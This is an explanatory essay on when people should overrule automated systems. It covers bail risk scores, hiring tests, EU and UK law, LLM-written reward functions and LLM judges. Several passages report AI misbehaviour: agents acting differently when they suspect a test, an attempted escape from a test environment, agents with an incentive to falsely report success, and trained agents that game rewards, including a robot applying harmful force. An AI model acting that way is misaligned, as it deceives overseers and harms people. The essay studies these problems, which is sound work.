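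Tests can't easily show how often agents will stop in practice. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six models behaved worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose improved its behaviour, and giving it a false purpose worsened it. Safety tests may therefore exaggerate how badly some agents behave, though a model that guessed the purpose correctly could look safer than it is.

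### Fixed rules and judgement

A rule fixed in advance works better when the people in charge want a particular result, because they can't adjust it to suit the data. It also works better when they check noisy results often, or when the process moves too fast for them to follow. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such automatic check, which blocks an attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

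Judgement does better when something happens that the people who wrote the rule didn't foresee. A boundary based on p-values could not have shown the leukaemia committee that the benefit was too large to believe. But judgement needs time and information, and it is unreliable when the person deciding has an interest in continuing. Trials therefore give the decision to an independent committee. A company that wants to release a model has a similar conflict of interest, and an agent rewarded for finishing has an incentive to report success. Designers also can't leave it to the agent to decide when to ask, because a machine that is confident but wrong has no incentive to ask, as in the off-switch game.

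The two work well together when a rule determines which decisions need a person. Anthropic argues against requiring approval for every action because it expects this to cause delay without necessarily making agents safer. In its data, only about 0.8 per cent of agents' actions seemed irreversible. Requiring approval for those alone would mean about eight requests per 1,000 actions, few enough for someone to read each one. The difficulty is recognising those actions, since Claude made these classifications too, and missing one could matter more than hundreds of correct approvals.

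The people who can stop an automated process don't have to be the ones who can let it continue. Where a pause is safe and causes little disruption, anyone who notices harm should be able to order one. Continuing past a limit can do permanent damage, so someone who doesn't benefit from continuing should have to agree to it. The EU's AI Act requires a way to halt high-risk systems, but somebody still has to act before the system stops. With an expiry date, a process or setting ends unless someone acts to renew it. The emergency weight on distance for donor lungs has an expiry date, so the people who want to keep it have to make the case again.

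## Do people improve decisions when they overrule the system?

An override changes only one case, as when a judge releases a defendant whose risk score favors detention, while stopping an automated process usually affects many cases at once. Overrides improve decisions if people often know something relevant that the formula lacks, and make them worse if people often wrongly believe they do.

### The broken leg

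The psychologist Paul Meehl described the problem in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A statistical table might give a 90 per cent chance that a Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday, but someone who knows that Glotz has just broken his leg will put the chance near zero. Meehl accepted that people can spot such exceptions, but wanted to count how often they are right when they think they have found one (Recht, 2025, *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*).

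The count matters because false alarms can easily outweigh real discoveries. Suppose a formula makes the right yes-or-no prediction in 800 of 1,000 cases. Of the 200 it gets wrong, 20 involve the equivalent of a broken leg, and a person notices and corrects all 20. The person also mistakenly sees a broken leg in 60 other cases. If the formula is right in 80 per cent of those 60, reversing its predictions corrects 12 and spoils 48. Overall, the number of right predictions falls from 800 to 784. With only 20 false alarms, it would rise to 808. The person breaks even at about 33 false alarms for 20 real discoveries.

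Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reviewed 136 studies that compared people's predictions with a formula's, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and people were clearly better in eight. A clear difference meant something like 60 per cent of predictions right against 50. The eight studies that favoured people had nothing obvious in common, and people's training and experience made little or no difference.

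In most of these studies, people had all the formula's information and more. In a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin, counsellors predicted college students' grades from test scores, school records, personality inventories and an interview. An equation that used only one test score and the school record predicted women's grades as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better. The extra information did not help the counsellors, perhaps because it included few facts decisive enough to justify overruling the equation.

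Recht argues that formulas win such contests almost by definition, because researchers judge both sides on their average score. Suppose 30 per cent of parolees with identical records reoffend. The Brier score, a common measure, penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the person reoffends and 0 if not. Forecasting 0.3 for everyone gives an average penalty of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, and no other single forecast does better. A person who forecasts 0.1 for half of them and 0.5 for the rest, without knowing anything that separates the two halves, gets an average penalty of 0.25.

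That argument assumes the person and the formula have the same information, so it doesn't rule out useful overrides. It also assumes that the future resembles the past. Recht notes that medical risk scores can stay in use for decades even though they become ineffective within years. People who override an outdated score may well be right.

Another limit is that most of the older studies compared people with a formula, whereas someone who overrules a system has already seen its answer and can choose when to depart from it. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, treats decisions made with a score as a separate question, because a score can outperform judges and still fail to improve their decisions.

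### Judges who overrule a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured the effect of overrides by bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges receive a report that scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing a court date and on the risk of a new arrest. The tool recommends detaining defendants who score 6 for new arrest, but judges may overrule its recommendations for any reason. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges did so in 18 per cent of 37,855 cases. They detained 12 per cent of the defendants the tool would have released, and released 54 per cent of those it would have detained.

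More of a lenient judge's defendants may misbehave simply because more of them are released. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85 per cent of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the tool had released the 85 per cent with the lowest scores.

They could not look this up, because some of the people the tool would have released were in jail. But the court assigned judges to cases almost at random among defendants arrested at the same time and place, so every judge saw a similar mix. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers could extend the trend across judges to a release rate of 100 per cent and estimate how often all the defendants below that score would have missed court or been arrested again.

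An estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the tool. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15 per cent. An estimated 69 per cent of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. That figure has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be under half or nearly all.

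The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the tool. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and treated the facts in the score similarly, so the difference seems to lie in how they used facts outside the score. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warnings from the court's pretrial officers. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the stronger judges put more emphasis on mental health, drug use and money, and the weaker ones on demographic factors such as race.

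Judges' skill seems to last, since a judge's results in the first half of the period predicted those in the second. But it would be hard to let only the good judges override, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably, even with hundreds of cases each. Judges with a past career in law enforcement performed worse, but none of the other characteristics the researchers checked, such as experience and political party, predicted performance.

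The evidence from other courts is less one-sided. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time, but their error rates didn't differ significantly from those of judges who never saw it. The trial's research team, led by Eli Ben-Michael, also found that relying on the score alone would have produced more errors than relying on the judges alone, because the score recommended cash bail too readily. Judges may therefore improve decisions when they overrule a poor score.

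Judges also respond to the blame they might face. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail decisions made with and without an explicit recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that recommendations change the risk a decision carries for the judge, who can point to the tool if a released defendant commits a crime. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. A low override rate can therefore reflect judges protecting themselves rather than agreeing with the tool.

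### Hiring managers and child-welfare screeners

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hire for low-skilled service jobs similar to call-centre work or data entry. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but let managers hire whom they liked. The firms worried most about turnover, since the typical worker left after 99 days, including several weeks of paid training. Among workers who had left, greens had stayed 12 days longer than yellows, and yellows 18 days longer than reds.

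Hiring a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a green or yellow one, counted as an exception. Managers made about 22 per cent of the exceptions they could have made. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people whose stays were about 6 per cent shorter. Introducing the test lengthened workers' stays by about 26 per cent at locations with an average exception rate, but by about 9 per cent where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

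If managers had made exceptions because they knew better, the people they chose should have stayed longer than the people they passed over. The two groups could be compared because some applicants passed over one month were hired in a later one. Green applicants who had been passed over stayed about 14 per cent longer than the red applicants hired before them, and about 4 per cent longer than the yellow ones, though the second figure is uncertain. The study's main weakness is that its data show hires but not offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant only after every green one had declined would seem to have made an exception.

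Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better at overruling their system. They use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and a technical fault caused the software to show wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. The screeners could see much of each family's history themselves, so they could notice when a score didn't fit it.

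These findings are compatible because a person may add nothing to a formula that is working but still catch one that has broken down. In most of the bail and hiring cases, the tool was working as its designers intended.

Experiments show the same pattern. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI systems. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Together they tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when it outperformed people. There were losses on decision tasks, while results were more promising on tasks that involved creating something. Most of the experiments used older systems than those in use now, so as AI improves, a person's final say will probably raise accuracy in fewer tasks.

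### When an override only looks like a mistake

All these results depend on which outcomes the researchers measured. If a study measures one outcome and the decision-maker cares about several, a sensible override can look like an error. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues called this "omitted payoff bias" in a 2018 study of bail decisions in New York City.

Suppose a judge thinks a new offence by a released defendant does 100 units of harm. One defendant has a 30 per cent risk of offending and cares for small children, so the judge puts the harm of detention at 40. Another has a 20 per cent risk and no dependants, and the judge puts the harm of detention at 10.

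| Defendant | Expected harm if released | Harm if detained | Judge's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has small children | 30 | 40 | Release |
| No dependants | 20 | 10 | Detain |

A study that counts only new offences will show that the judge released the riskier person and jailed the safer one. The judge predicted both risks correctly but does not think new offences are all that matters.

One way to separate such disagreements from errors is to study decisions in which the law allows only one consideration. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail partly for this reason. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, the law allows judges to consider a defendant's circumstances only as evidence of risk, but some judges might still take a defendant's children into account for other reasons.

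Researchers can also score the same decisions again using other outcomes. Angelova and colleagues recalculated their main result in several ways:

| Test | Share of judges who did worse than the tool |
|---|---|
| Main result | 90% |
| Misconduct weighted by its cost to society | 91% |
| Separate estimates by race, age, education and charge | at least 74% |
| Comparison with a more advanced algorithm | 95% |

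They also checked whether the weaker judges were giving up accuracy to treat racial groups more equally. About a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps than the tool did, but these tended to be the more accurate judges. Hoffman and colleagues tested whether the workers managers hired as exceptions left sooner but worked faster. For the quarter of hires with data on output per hour, they found no sign of faster work and could rule out all but a very small gain.

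Such checks can cover only what somebody has measured, and court files do not record what detention does to a defendant's children. Ashesh Rambachan therefore specified which characteristics a judge might care about for their own sake, and used the New York data to test whether any weighting of mistaken releases against mistaken detentions could explain the judge's decisions. If none could, the judge must have been misjudging risk. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he found in 2024 that at least 20 per cent of judges were doing so.

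The gap between 20 and 90 per cent arises partly because the researchers set out to show different things. Rambachan estimates a minimum, and gives judges the benefit of the doubt about their aims. Angelova and colleagues assume that judges have the aims the law sets, which lets them detect many more mistakes. The two studies also cover different cities. Rambachan found that an algorithm would clearly improve decisions if it replaced judges only where they made systematic mistakes. Whether it should replace them in every case depended on how people weigh wrongful release against needless detention.

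Kleinberg and colleagues also found evidence that judges were inconsistent. They trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions, and releasing defendants according to the model led to less crime than the judges' actual decisions did. The model keeps a judge's usual weights but removes day-to-day variation. Some of that variation may reflect good reasons that aren't in the file, but if most of it did, removing it would be unlikely to reduce crime. The result does not show that the usual weights are right. Judges put too much emphasis on the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of something minor and jailing low-risk people accused of something serious.

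When an override does reflect another aim, someone must still decide whether that aim is legitimate. If a court thinks the harm to a defendant's children should count, it is fairer to change the function to count it for every defendant than to leave it to whichever judge happens to care. If the court thinks the harm should not count, the override was wrong even though the judge made no error of prediction.

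### Where the law puts the person

Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, restricts fully automated decisions only if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists the exceptions: a contract may require such a decision, a law may authorise it, or the person may give explicit consent. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. EU data protection authorities have said that the human involvement must be more than a "token review". Rijo connects decisions under Article 22 with an €825 million fine for Uber.

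The United Kingdom loosened its version on 5 February 2026. Organisations can now make significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, except when they use especially sensitive data, such as health records. In a September report on AI, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that the "mere presence" of a person does not amount to meaningful involvement (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants reviewers to have enough information and independence to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need the time and authority to act on that view.

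Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to understand its limits and the danger of relying on it too much. Where appropriate, they must be able to disregard or reverse its output, or stop it "in a safe state" with a button or similar procedure. The safe-state requirement addresses the concern that stopping a system can itself do harm. California is also regulating businesses that use automated decision-making technology, with duties that start on 1 January 2027.

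Most of these provisions have a person intervene in individual cases. The reviewer under Article 22 looks at one refused loan, and the overseer under Article 14 sets aside one output or halts the system. Neither provision gives that person a say in the weights, so the lender's formula stays the same however many refusals a reviewer reverses.

The field studies found that people often lower accuracy when they overrule the system in individual cases. The legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight and argued in 2022 that many require people to do things the evidence suggests they can't do reliably. He also warned that requiring oversight can make a flawed system look safe. Crick makes a similar point about an override that staff don't understand or that their managers discourage.

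The case for a right to contest decisions is stronger than this suggests. An official who looks through every file for exceptions will find many that aren't real, whereas an applicant who appeals often knows of a real one, such as a debt that belongs to somebody else with the same name. Appeals also help meet the demand for someone who can answer for a decision, which doesn't depend on accuracy alone. The bail and hiring studies didn't test appeals, so their results are a reason to doubt routine review by officials, but not to abolish the right to challenge a result. However, appeals depend on people knowing that software was involved and having the time to object.

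Some rules do come closer to regulating the weights. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. This brings the company that wrote the formula under Article 22, as well as the bank clerk who read the result. In 2025 the court added that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and can't refuse simply by claiming a trade secret. The parliamentary committee recommended prior approval for high-risk systems, which would let a regulator question a function before anyone used it. The AI Act also makes providers monitor how their high-risk systems perform after sale.

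A sensible next step would be to require organisations that let people reverse individual decisions to record the reversals, look for patterns in them and report what they changed in the formula as a result.

### Learning from recorded overrides

Suppose the treatment programme lets a nurse move patient B ahead of patient A and logs the change. The nurse may think that urgency deserves less than 3/7 of the weight, or may have noticed that A's condition improved overnight. These reasons look identical in a log that records only who went first, so the form should have a space for the reason.

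Patterns in the overrides can then show what to revise. If 40 of 50 overrides move up patients who live alone, the function probably lacks an attribute for living alone. Recovery records can show whether living alone makes treatment more urgent, but not whether it should count for its own sake. If the overrides have nothing in common, they are more likely to reflect facts about individual patients, or noise.

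The usefulness of overrides to a designer also depends on who made them. In the bail study, the stronger judges considered warnings from pretrial officers that the tool did not use, so adding those warnings to the score would be worth testing. But a designer who fitted a new score to all 62 judges' overrides would mostly copy the habits of the weaker majority, including their excessive suspicion of out-of-state addresses.

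Selection bias makes it hard to separate good overrides from bad by their outcomes. A court finds out whether a defendant reoffends only if a judge releases that person. Suppose a tool recommends detaining 100 people, and judges release 54 of them, of whom 30 per cent reoffend. If the judges picked the safer ones, the other 46 might have reoffended at a rate of 50 per cent if released, which would make the overall rate about 39 per cent. A designer who looked only at the 54 would conclude that the tool exaggerates risk and would lower the scores of the whole group, including those the judges had good reason to detain.

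Angelova and colleagues worked out what their data would show if they ignored the random assignment of judges. The share of judges who did worse than the tool could then have been anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent, depending on how the detained defendants would have behaved if released.

Selection also affects which overrides occur. If a nurse needs a supervisor's signature to move a patient up but not to leave the ranking alone, many disagreements will go unrecorded. The bail judges followed the tool more closely before elections, but not because they had changed their minds about the defendants. A designer who assumed that every accepted output showed agreement with the current weights would misread outputs that people accepted out of fear or haste.

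Even a freely made override may not be what the person would choose on reflection. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of software that learns from radiologists' diagnoses. The software predicts what a radiologist will decide in the moment, but its designers want it to predict the radiologist's considered judgement. One remedy is to ask people to decide a sample of their overridden cases again some weeks later, without showing them their original decisions, and to learn only from the overrides they repeat.

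When nearly identical defendants get different decisions because they had different judges, the inconsistency is useful because it resembles an experiment. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) presents a model in which an algorithm can remove the biases in past human decisions if those decisions are noisy enough. If every manager had always rejected applicants without a degree, no data would show how such applicants perform, and an algorithm would learn to reject them too. A few managers who sometimes hired these applicants would provide the missing data.

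Organisations can create such evidence where mistakes do little harm. A firm could let managers propose exceptions to a hiring test, then accept or reject each one at random. Suppose 60 per cent of the people hired as exceptions stay a year, compared with 50 per cent of the people the test would have chosen. With 100 hires in each group, the 10-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so the firm would need several hundred hires before relying on the result. It should also have people who haven't seen the score review a random sample of ordinary cases, because managers propose exceptions only for applicants they notice.

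A court can assign judges to cases at random, as many already do, and keep the records researchers need to compare the judges. This avoids deciding at random whom to jail, which would be unethical.

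## Can AI systems do the calibration themselves?

Language models can now attempt the slow work of reading recorded overrides, working out what people wanted and revising a formula to match, though they are better suited to some parts than others. A trial run can show whether a formula written by a model trains a robot well, and a survey can show whether a model has predicted people's preferences correctly, but neither can show what the formula ought to reward.

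### Writing the formula

Most systems that write reward functions run in a loop. A language model reads a description of the task, usually with the simulator's code, and writes several reward functions as short programs. The system trains an agent on each one. The model then reads the results, often including how each part of the reward changed during training, and revises the most successful function.

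*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 write 16 reward functions a round for five rounds, and ran the whole search five times for each task. The resulting functions did better than ones written by experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated robot tasks. But people had already decided what counted as success and written a measure of it for each task.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six systems of this kind. In one round on a button-pressing task, eight reward functions from the same model produced agents with success rates from 0 to 89 per cent, so a function that looks plausible still has to be tested. Extra rounds helped less and less, probably because most of the functions were weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights.

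Two of the researchers watched recordings of the trained agents and found that high scores did not always mean good behaviour. On walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 agents earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward, and all nine moved unnaturally. A simple script that made the figure hop while facing backwards scored about as well. A robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch also scored well, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The benchmark's reward put too little weight on force, or none. Two raters are very few, but hardly anyone would dispute that this robot behaved badly.

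Some loops also leave the terminal conditions unchanged. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) includes a Eureka-style search, run with GPT-6 Astra, that kept the termination rules fixed throughout. For the car that scores better by crashing, such a search could raise the crash penalty, but it could not make the step costs continue after a crash.

Other systems let people describe what they want in words. *Reward Copilot for RL-driven Systems Optimization* (Tandon, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) asks users for minimum requirements and a ranking of the metrics, and a model writes the formula. *ERFSL* (2026) turns each requirement into a part of the reward, then has a model try five sets of weights at a time. *VORTEX* (2025) uses no stated weights. One of its prompts asks for "slightly higher coverage" of a demographic group while keeping the total reward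 high. If the user doesn't decide how much "slightly" is, the model does. Running the system several times, as its developers suggest, would at least show the user different trade-offs. *ParetoChat* (2026) lets users explore trade-offs in conversation. A model turns their remarks into settings for an optimiser, then explains what they would give up with each solution.

### People who steer the loop

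People can also steer the search by watching what the agents do, which helps when nobody has a good measure of success. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) showed volunteers six videos a round, each from a different reward function, and asked them to pick the best and the worst. A language model then used those choices to write six new functions.

The volunteers made mistakes. One was looking for the simulated humanoid that ran fastest, and in the first round chose an agent that scored 4.5 over one that scored 5.9. The two ran in slightly different directions, which made their speeds hard to compare on video. In the fourth round, the same volunteer chose a 6.4 over a 6.8. The chosen agents' scores still rose from 4.5 to 7.0 over five rounds because the volunteer reliably rejected the worst agents.

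Mistakes like these probably reduced the benefit of the feedback. The best score on this task was 8.4 with volunteers, 9.2 when a computer made error-free choices, and 8.3 with no feedback, though the volunteers worked with a different version of GPT-4.

On another task, the aim was to make the humanoid jump like a real person. In the first round, a volunteer rejected an agent that got off the ground by lifting one leg and chose one that tried to jump with both legs but never left the ground. Judged by height off the ground, this choice was an error, but it turned out well. By the fifth round, the humanoid was bending both knees and jumping much as a person does, and 17 of 20 other people preferred the result to the best jump produced without feedback.

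### Predicting what people would prefer

Models can also take the volunteer's place. Developers often have one language model judge another's answers because human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of answers, overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and detail.

Among 19 of the models, pairs that chose different winners still agreed on 86 per cent of the attribute comparisons. For example, the models split 8 to 11 over which of two answers about home workouts was better, but all 19 found the second more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable answer found the first more insightful. Agreement was much lower on some important attributes, including factual accuracy (64 per cent).

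Much of the remaining disagreement came from the weights. Cao and colleagues estimated each model's weights from its choices. The estimates for a given model were nearly the same in both halves of the data, but they differed considerably between models. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Anyone who picks a model as a judge therefore also picks its weights, usually without seeing them.

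The remedy kept each model's attribute judgements and fitted new weights to the labels the judge was supposed to match. Average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5 to 72.0 per cent, and all 21 models improved. Only some of the labels came from people, and more than a quarter of the final judgements still disagreed with the labels. But the method lets people read and change the weights.

Models have done worse on moral trade-offs. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared people's choices between kidney patients with those of models up to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' choices matched those of most people when one patient had a clearly stronger claim, but often differed when the claims conflicted. People generally gave more weight to a patient's age than to drinking, while many of the models did the reverse.

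The models' answers also reflected too little doubt. People chose against the majority in 17 per cent of their answers, compared with 0.2 to 6 per cent for the models, and the models rarely chose to toss a coin. Training on 3,960 human decisions raised one model's accuracy from 58 to 77 per cent, about the same as a simple decision tree fitted to the same data. Training also led models to choose the coin more often, but more than 60 per cent of their coin tosses were in cases where the person had made a choice. Newer models may do better, but a designer would need to test them on contested cases, since easy ones reveal little.

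### Agreement on average

A model can match the average person well and still be wrong about many people. Suppose that, for every pair of answers, three of five raters prefer one and two prefer the other. A model that always picks the majority's answer agrees with the pooled verdict 100 per cent of the time, while two raters picked at random agree only 40 per cent of the time. The model therefore looks far more reliable than a person, although it contradicts two of the five raters on every pair. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found this problem in evaluations of software tasks, where comparing models with pooled labels often made them seem to equal or surpass human raters.

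People who disagree with the majority may also be similar in age or education. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 chatbots. Rankings varied more with age than with ethnicity or politics. One Mistral model came second among Britons aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 or over. *MixDPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern by education. A trained model fitted some groups' preferences much better than others', and tended to do worst for the groups that had supplied the least data.

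How well a model agrees with people also depends on the type of question. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) measured agreement in a small test with three annotators from Singapore, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model agreed with the annotators on which answer was better overall (0.57) about as well as they agreed with one another (0.55). Its agreement with them fell to 0.32 on whether an answer was true to the group it was meant to represent.

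Adding more models is a poor substitute for asking more people, since models that make the same errors provide little more evidence than one model. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested how well eight models matched people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, where the verdict could be the first answer, the second or a tie. A majority vote of the eight was right only about half the time, and a single small model trained on human preferences did better.

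*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that merging everyone's preferences into one reward always involves a value choice and suppresses minority views. It proposes learning each person's preferences separately. This suits a chatbot, which can be brief with one user and thorough with another, but not kidney allocation, where patients need one shared rule and somebody has to decide how to combine people's views into it.

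### When the rubric leaves the winner open

Developers often give a model judge a rubric, a written list of criteria. A rubric can be clear about each criterion and still not determine a winner. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to someone asking how to get to a campus. The first names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the second picks a single option and stays under 12 words. Each answer meets a different two of the rubric's four criteria. If the two criteria the first answer meets have weights of 0.35 each and the other two have weights of 0.15 each, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are reversed, it loses by the same margin.

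When each of two answers is better on at least one criterion, a judge that names a winner has added a trade-off that the rubric doesn't contain. Pan and colleagues call this "silent value completion" if the judge doesn't declare what it added. To test for it, they built 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks, scored on five pass-or-fail criteria; 1,345 of the pairs had this kind of conflict. They told the models to name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and no worse on any other, and not to use weights or majority voting. In the simplest version, the prompt listed which answer was better on each criterion, so the models didn't have to read the answers.

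| What the models judged | Rule for conflicts | Conflicts in which they named a winner |
|---|---|---|
| Listed results, six models without step-by-step reasoning | Name no winner | 9% to 81%, depending on the model |
| Listed results, three models with reasoning | Name no winner | 2 of 9,720 |
| The answers themselves, GPT-6.1-sol | Name no winner | 0 of 400 |
| The answers themselves, GPT-6.1-sol | None given | 176 of 400 |

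The six models without reasoning correctly handled every pair that had no conflict, so they had understood the task. Pan and colleagues then swapped the order of the answers. In all 577 cases where a model chose the same answer both times, it chose the one that won on more criteria. The prompt had banned this majority rule.

Reasoning almost eliminated this failure, but it can't supply a trade-off that the rubric leaves out. When GPT-6.1-sol was given no rule for handling conflicts, it named a winner in 176 of them (44 per cent), and in 119 of those it didn't mention the assumption it had relied on. The prompts with and without the rule also asked for different output formats, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. Still, most rubrics in ordinary use have no rule for conflicts, so the last row of the table is the most realistic.

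An AI judge can also miss a trade-off when it scores the answers, before it reaches a verdict. Pan and colleagues used 23 pairs of chatbot answers on which four human raters all saw the same conflict between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Even with the rule stated, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgements. It never broke the rule, because its own scores showed no conflict in those cases. A person checking only whether it had followed the rule would have found nothing wrong.

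The same thing happens when people supply the scores. When the researchers applied the rule to each rater's own scores, the result conflicted with that rater's overall preference in 0.6 per cent of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the average scores of the other three raters instead, the figure rose to 28.8 per cent. People therefore need to agree on who does the scoring as well as on the rule.

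### Declaring a range of weights

The remedy that Pan and colleagues propose is to have people declare a range of acceptable weights and let the system name a winner only if the same option wins throughout the range. For each criterion, let x be 1 if the first option is better, −1 if it is worse and 0 if the two are equal. A computer finds the smallest and largest values of

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

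over all the permitted weights. If both values are positive, the first option wins, and if both are negative, the second does. Otherwise the system leaves the case open, and people can either decide it themselves or narrow the range and record that they did so.

People can agree on a range for a weight much more easily than on an exact value. Suppose the committee for the treatment programme can agree only that urgency deserves between 0.5 and 0.7 of the weight. Patient A's lead is then between 0.05 and 0.19, so A goes first and the committee has nothing more to settle. If the range is 0.4 to 0.6, the lead is between −0.02 and 0.12, so the case goes back to the committee.

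Pan and colleagues measured the drawbacks on Petrova and colleagues' chatbot data, which has four criteria. Requiring one answer to be at least as good as the other on every criterion decided 78.0 per cent of comparisons. Allowing each weight to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4 raised that to 80.5 per cent, because three criteria together have at least 0.6 of the weight and could now outweigh the fourth. About a fifth of comparisons remained undecided. The newly decided cases contradicted people's overall preference 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 0.9 per cent for those the stricter rule had already decided.

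People can set the range of allowed weights to protect a criterion they care about. When the researchers let the weight on trust, ethics and safety go as high as 0.55, the other three criteria could no longer outweigh it, and 238 more cases stayed open.

Some people can't name a range either, so the researchers also inferred ranges from up to four of each rater's past choices, much as Shi and Knox's method narrows the possible weights with each answer. This was riskier, as 16 of 106 newly decided cases contradicted the rater's preference. For 2 of the 80 raters, no set of weights fitted even those few choices.

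A rubric can instead state its weights outright. For OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), a test of chatbots' medical answers, 262 doctors helped write and weight the criteria for 5,000 conversations, with each criterion worth between −10 and 10 points. A model checks which criteria an answer meets, but it doesn't decide how much each one counts. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. Suppose that, for a question about chest pain, telling the person to call an ambulance is worth 10 points and using plain language is worth 4. An answer full of jargon that recommends the ambulance gets 10 of 14 points, and a plain one that leaves it out gets 4.

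The model can still misjudge whether an answer meets a criterion, and patients might not share the doctors' priorities. But anyone can see the points and dispute them. Giving each point value a range would also show which verdicts depend on the exact numbers. If each value could be off by 2, the ambulance would still have more points, 8 to 6 at worst.

### Does consistency give a model the right to choose?

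The best argument for letting models set the weights is that they may eventually make trade-offs more consistently than people do. The kidney studies showed that people waver when a decision is close, and a model that applied one set of weights to everyone would at least treat similar patients the same way.

AI systems cannot yet do every part of the calibration reliably. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had four smaller models judge whether AI agents had behaved safely under a written policy. They then reworded the policy in ways that three annotators had certified as keeping its meaning. The rewording changed up to 9.1 per cent of verdicts, on top of the changes that came from asking again with the same wording. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no such increase, so this weakness may well fade.

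Even perfect consistency would not show which weights are right. Cao and colleagues' 21 models each had stable weights, but the weights differed from model to model. A model can also be consistent because it ignores things that matter. In Dickerson and colleagues' study, two DeepSeek models always gave the kidney to the younger patient. People usually did too, but they sometimes made an exception when the younger patient drank heavily and had a serious illness.

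A good enough model might eventually predict what people would conclude after careful thought better than a tired committee could. The committee should then take the prediction seriously as evidence. But it would still be a prediction about people's values, which those people could check and reject, and patients would still have no one to hold accountable for the result. Dickerson and colleagues add that a model's single confident answer to a contested question hides the disagreement that might lead someone to object.

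This argument allows a committee to adopt weights that a model proposed instead of working out every weight by hand, provided the committee sees the trade-offs and takes responsibility for them. A model could also look for contradictions in the committee's past decisions, a task that calls for consistency.

### What developers' own rules say

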